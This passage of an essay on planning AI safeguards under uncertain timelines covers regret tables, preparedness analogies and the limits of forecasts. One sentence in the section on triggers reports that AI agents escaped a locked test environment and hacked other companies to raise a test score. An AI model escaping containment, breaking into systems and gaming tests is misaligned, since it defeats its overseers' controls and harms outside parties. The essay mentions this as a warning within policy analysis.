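Planners can also look for a policy that does acceptably whether AI advances quickly or slowly. Researchers at RAND call this robust decision-making. In the 2000s they helped southern California's Inland Empire Utilities Agency test its 25-year water plan against hundreds of possible futures, which differed in factors such as rainfall, demand and the cost of imported water. The plan did badly if the climate became drier and the agency missed its groundwater storage goals. Saving more water early, and adding supplies later if shortages seemed likely, made the plan work in many more of the futures.

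The same reasoning can apply to AI. The table shows invented total costs, including harm, for three policies and three possible arrival dates for a dangerous capability.

| Policy | Arrives 2028 | Arrives 2035 | Arrives 2050 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for better forecasts | 100 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Build every safeguard now | 40 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Build the slowest parts now and the rest when tests show a need | 50 | 25 | 20 | 10 |

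Regret is the difference between a policy's cost and the cost of the cheapest policy for the same arrival date. If the capability arrives in 2028, waiting costs 100 and building everything now costs 40, so waiting has a regret of 60. Starting now on only the parts that take longest to build never has a regret above 10. The planner can calculate this without assigning probabilities to the dates.

Robust planning still requires the planner to decide which dates to include and estimate the costs. Adding a very unlikely disaster could change the answer, because the method gives it as much weight as a likely outcome. The method therefore works best for measures that are useful on almost any date. Protecting AI models from theft is one example, since a stolen model could be dangerous in 2027 or 2047.

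### Preparing without predicting

Governments prepare for wars and pandemics without knowing when they will come. Finland, for example, has shelters with room for most of its population.

COVID-19 vaccines show how preparation can make up for poor prediction. Researchers studying MERS, a related disease, had already learned how to stabilise the spike protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells. When Chinese scientists published the genome of the new virus in January 2020, Moderna and US government scientists designed a vaccine within days. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, and British and American regulators authorised the first vaccines in December. The earlier research shortened the time needed to respond. Cutting the time needed to build a safeguard from four years to two would help in the same way.

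Preparation for AI could include practising how to shut down a misbehaving system or keep hospitals running if a cyberattack disables their software. But governments often neglect preparation when nothing goes wrong for a while. The US used up much of its emergency stock of N95 masks in the 2009 flu pandemic and had not properly replaced them by 2020. Preparation also works best against familiar kinds of harm. The MERS research helped against COVID-19 because both diseases are caused by coronaviruses, but a new AI capability may not closely resemble any earlier one.

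### When triggers come too late

A trigger is useful only if people have time to respond after it. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. A company that needs a year to prepare for AI that can do eight-hour tasks must therefore act when AI can do one-hour tasks. If it needs four years, it must act when AI can do tasks of about seven seconds, a point AI passed long ago. Triggers therefore suit responses that take weeks or months, while projects that take years have to start based on a forecast, even a poor one.

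Tests designed to warn of a danger can also fail and become dangerous themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

Acting early is also risky, because planners may aim at the wrong technology. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers in several countries were writing rules that assumed AI would become more capable through bigger pretraining runs. There was growing evidence that this approach was reaching its limits, and companies were turning to models that reason for longer before answering. Caputo was right about reasoning models, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 shows. But pretraining didn't stall, so a law that ignored it would also have been a mistake. Larsen and colleagues describe a remarkable acceleration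 in OpenAI's pretraining results over the past year or so.

Some decisions depend on when technology will change, so planners cannot avoid estimating dates. A government deciding whether to build a power station for data centres has to estimate demand ten years ahead, and a student choosing a degree has to guess which jobs will exist in five years. Refusing to forecast usually means assuming that little will change. It is better to use a wide range of dates and prefer choices that can be changed later, such as building the power station in stages.

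### Where forecasts are still useful

Forecasts of AI benchmark scores have been fairly good a year ahead, so they can help a company decide which safeguards its next models will need. Forecasters should still allow for changes in the trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that an index of AI capability began growing 90% faster in April 2024. Someone who extended the old trend would have predicted only about half of the progress that followed.

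A forecaster who updates often can be useful without seeing far ahead. Karger and colleagues think that tournaments about catastrophic risks could be worthwhile even if they improved foresight only one to five years ahead. They recommend watching several early warning signs that are each linked to the long-run outcome but not closely linked to one another. A set of benchmarks would be a poor choice for AI because their scores tend to rise together. Lorica plans to watch how much of the work on new models is done by AI, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

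The supply of computing power should also be easier to forecast than what AI will do with it. A large data centre usually takes more than a year to build and a chip factory takes several, so outsiders can see much of the next two years' supply in orders, building permits and satellite images. The main danger is delay. Kokotajlo, for example, expected chip factories too soon. Forecasts of computing power can also improve predictions of AI progress. Leaving aside AI's own contribution to research, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that progress would be held back by slower growth in computing power for training.

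A conditional question is about what will happen if something else happens first. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would change, under several hypothetical conditions. Eighteen people are too few for firm conclusions, but conditional questions can help planners choose triggers. If forecasters expect rapid change to follow a test result, that result may be a good trigger even if nobody knows when it will come.

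Planners need to word these questions carefully. Suppose forecasters say that serious accidents are more likely if companies agree to limit AI than if they don't. The forecasters may only expect companies to agree to limits after a run of accidents, rather than think that limits cause accidents. Alexander suggests distinguishing these explanations by also specifying other conditions, such as how many accidents had already happened. AI systems could forecast hundreds of such combinations for little money, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025, they did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now studying the problem with a replayable strategy game, in which researchers can change one decision and see what difference it makes.
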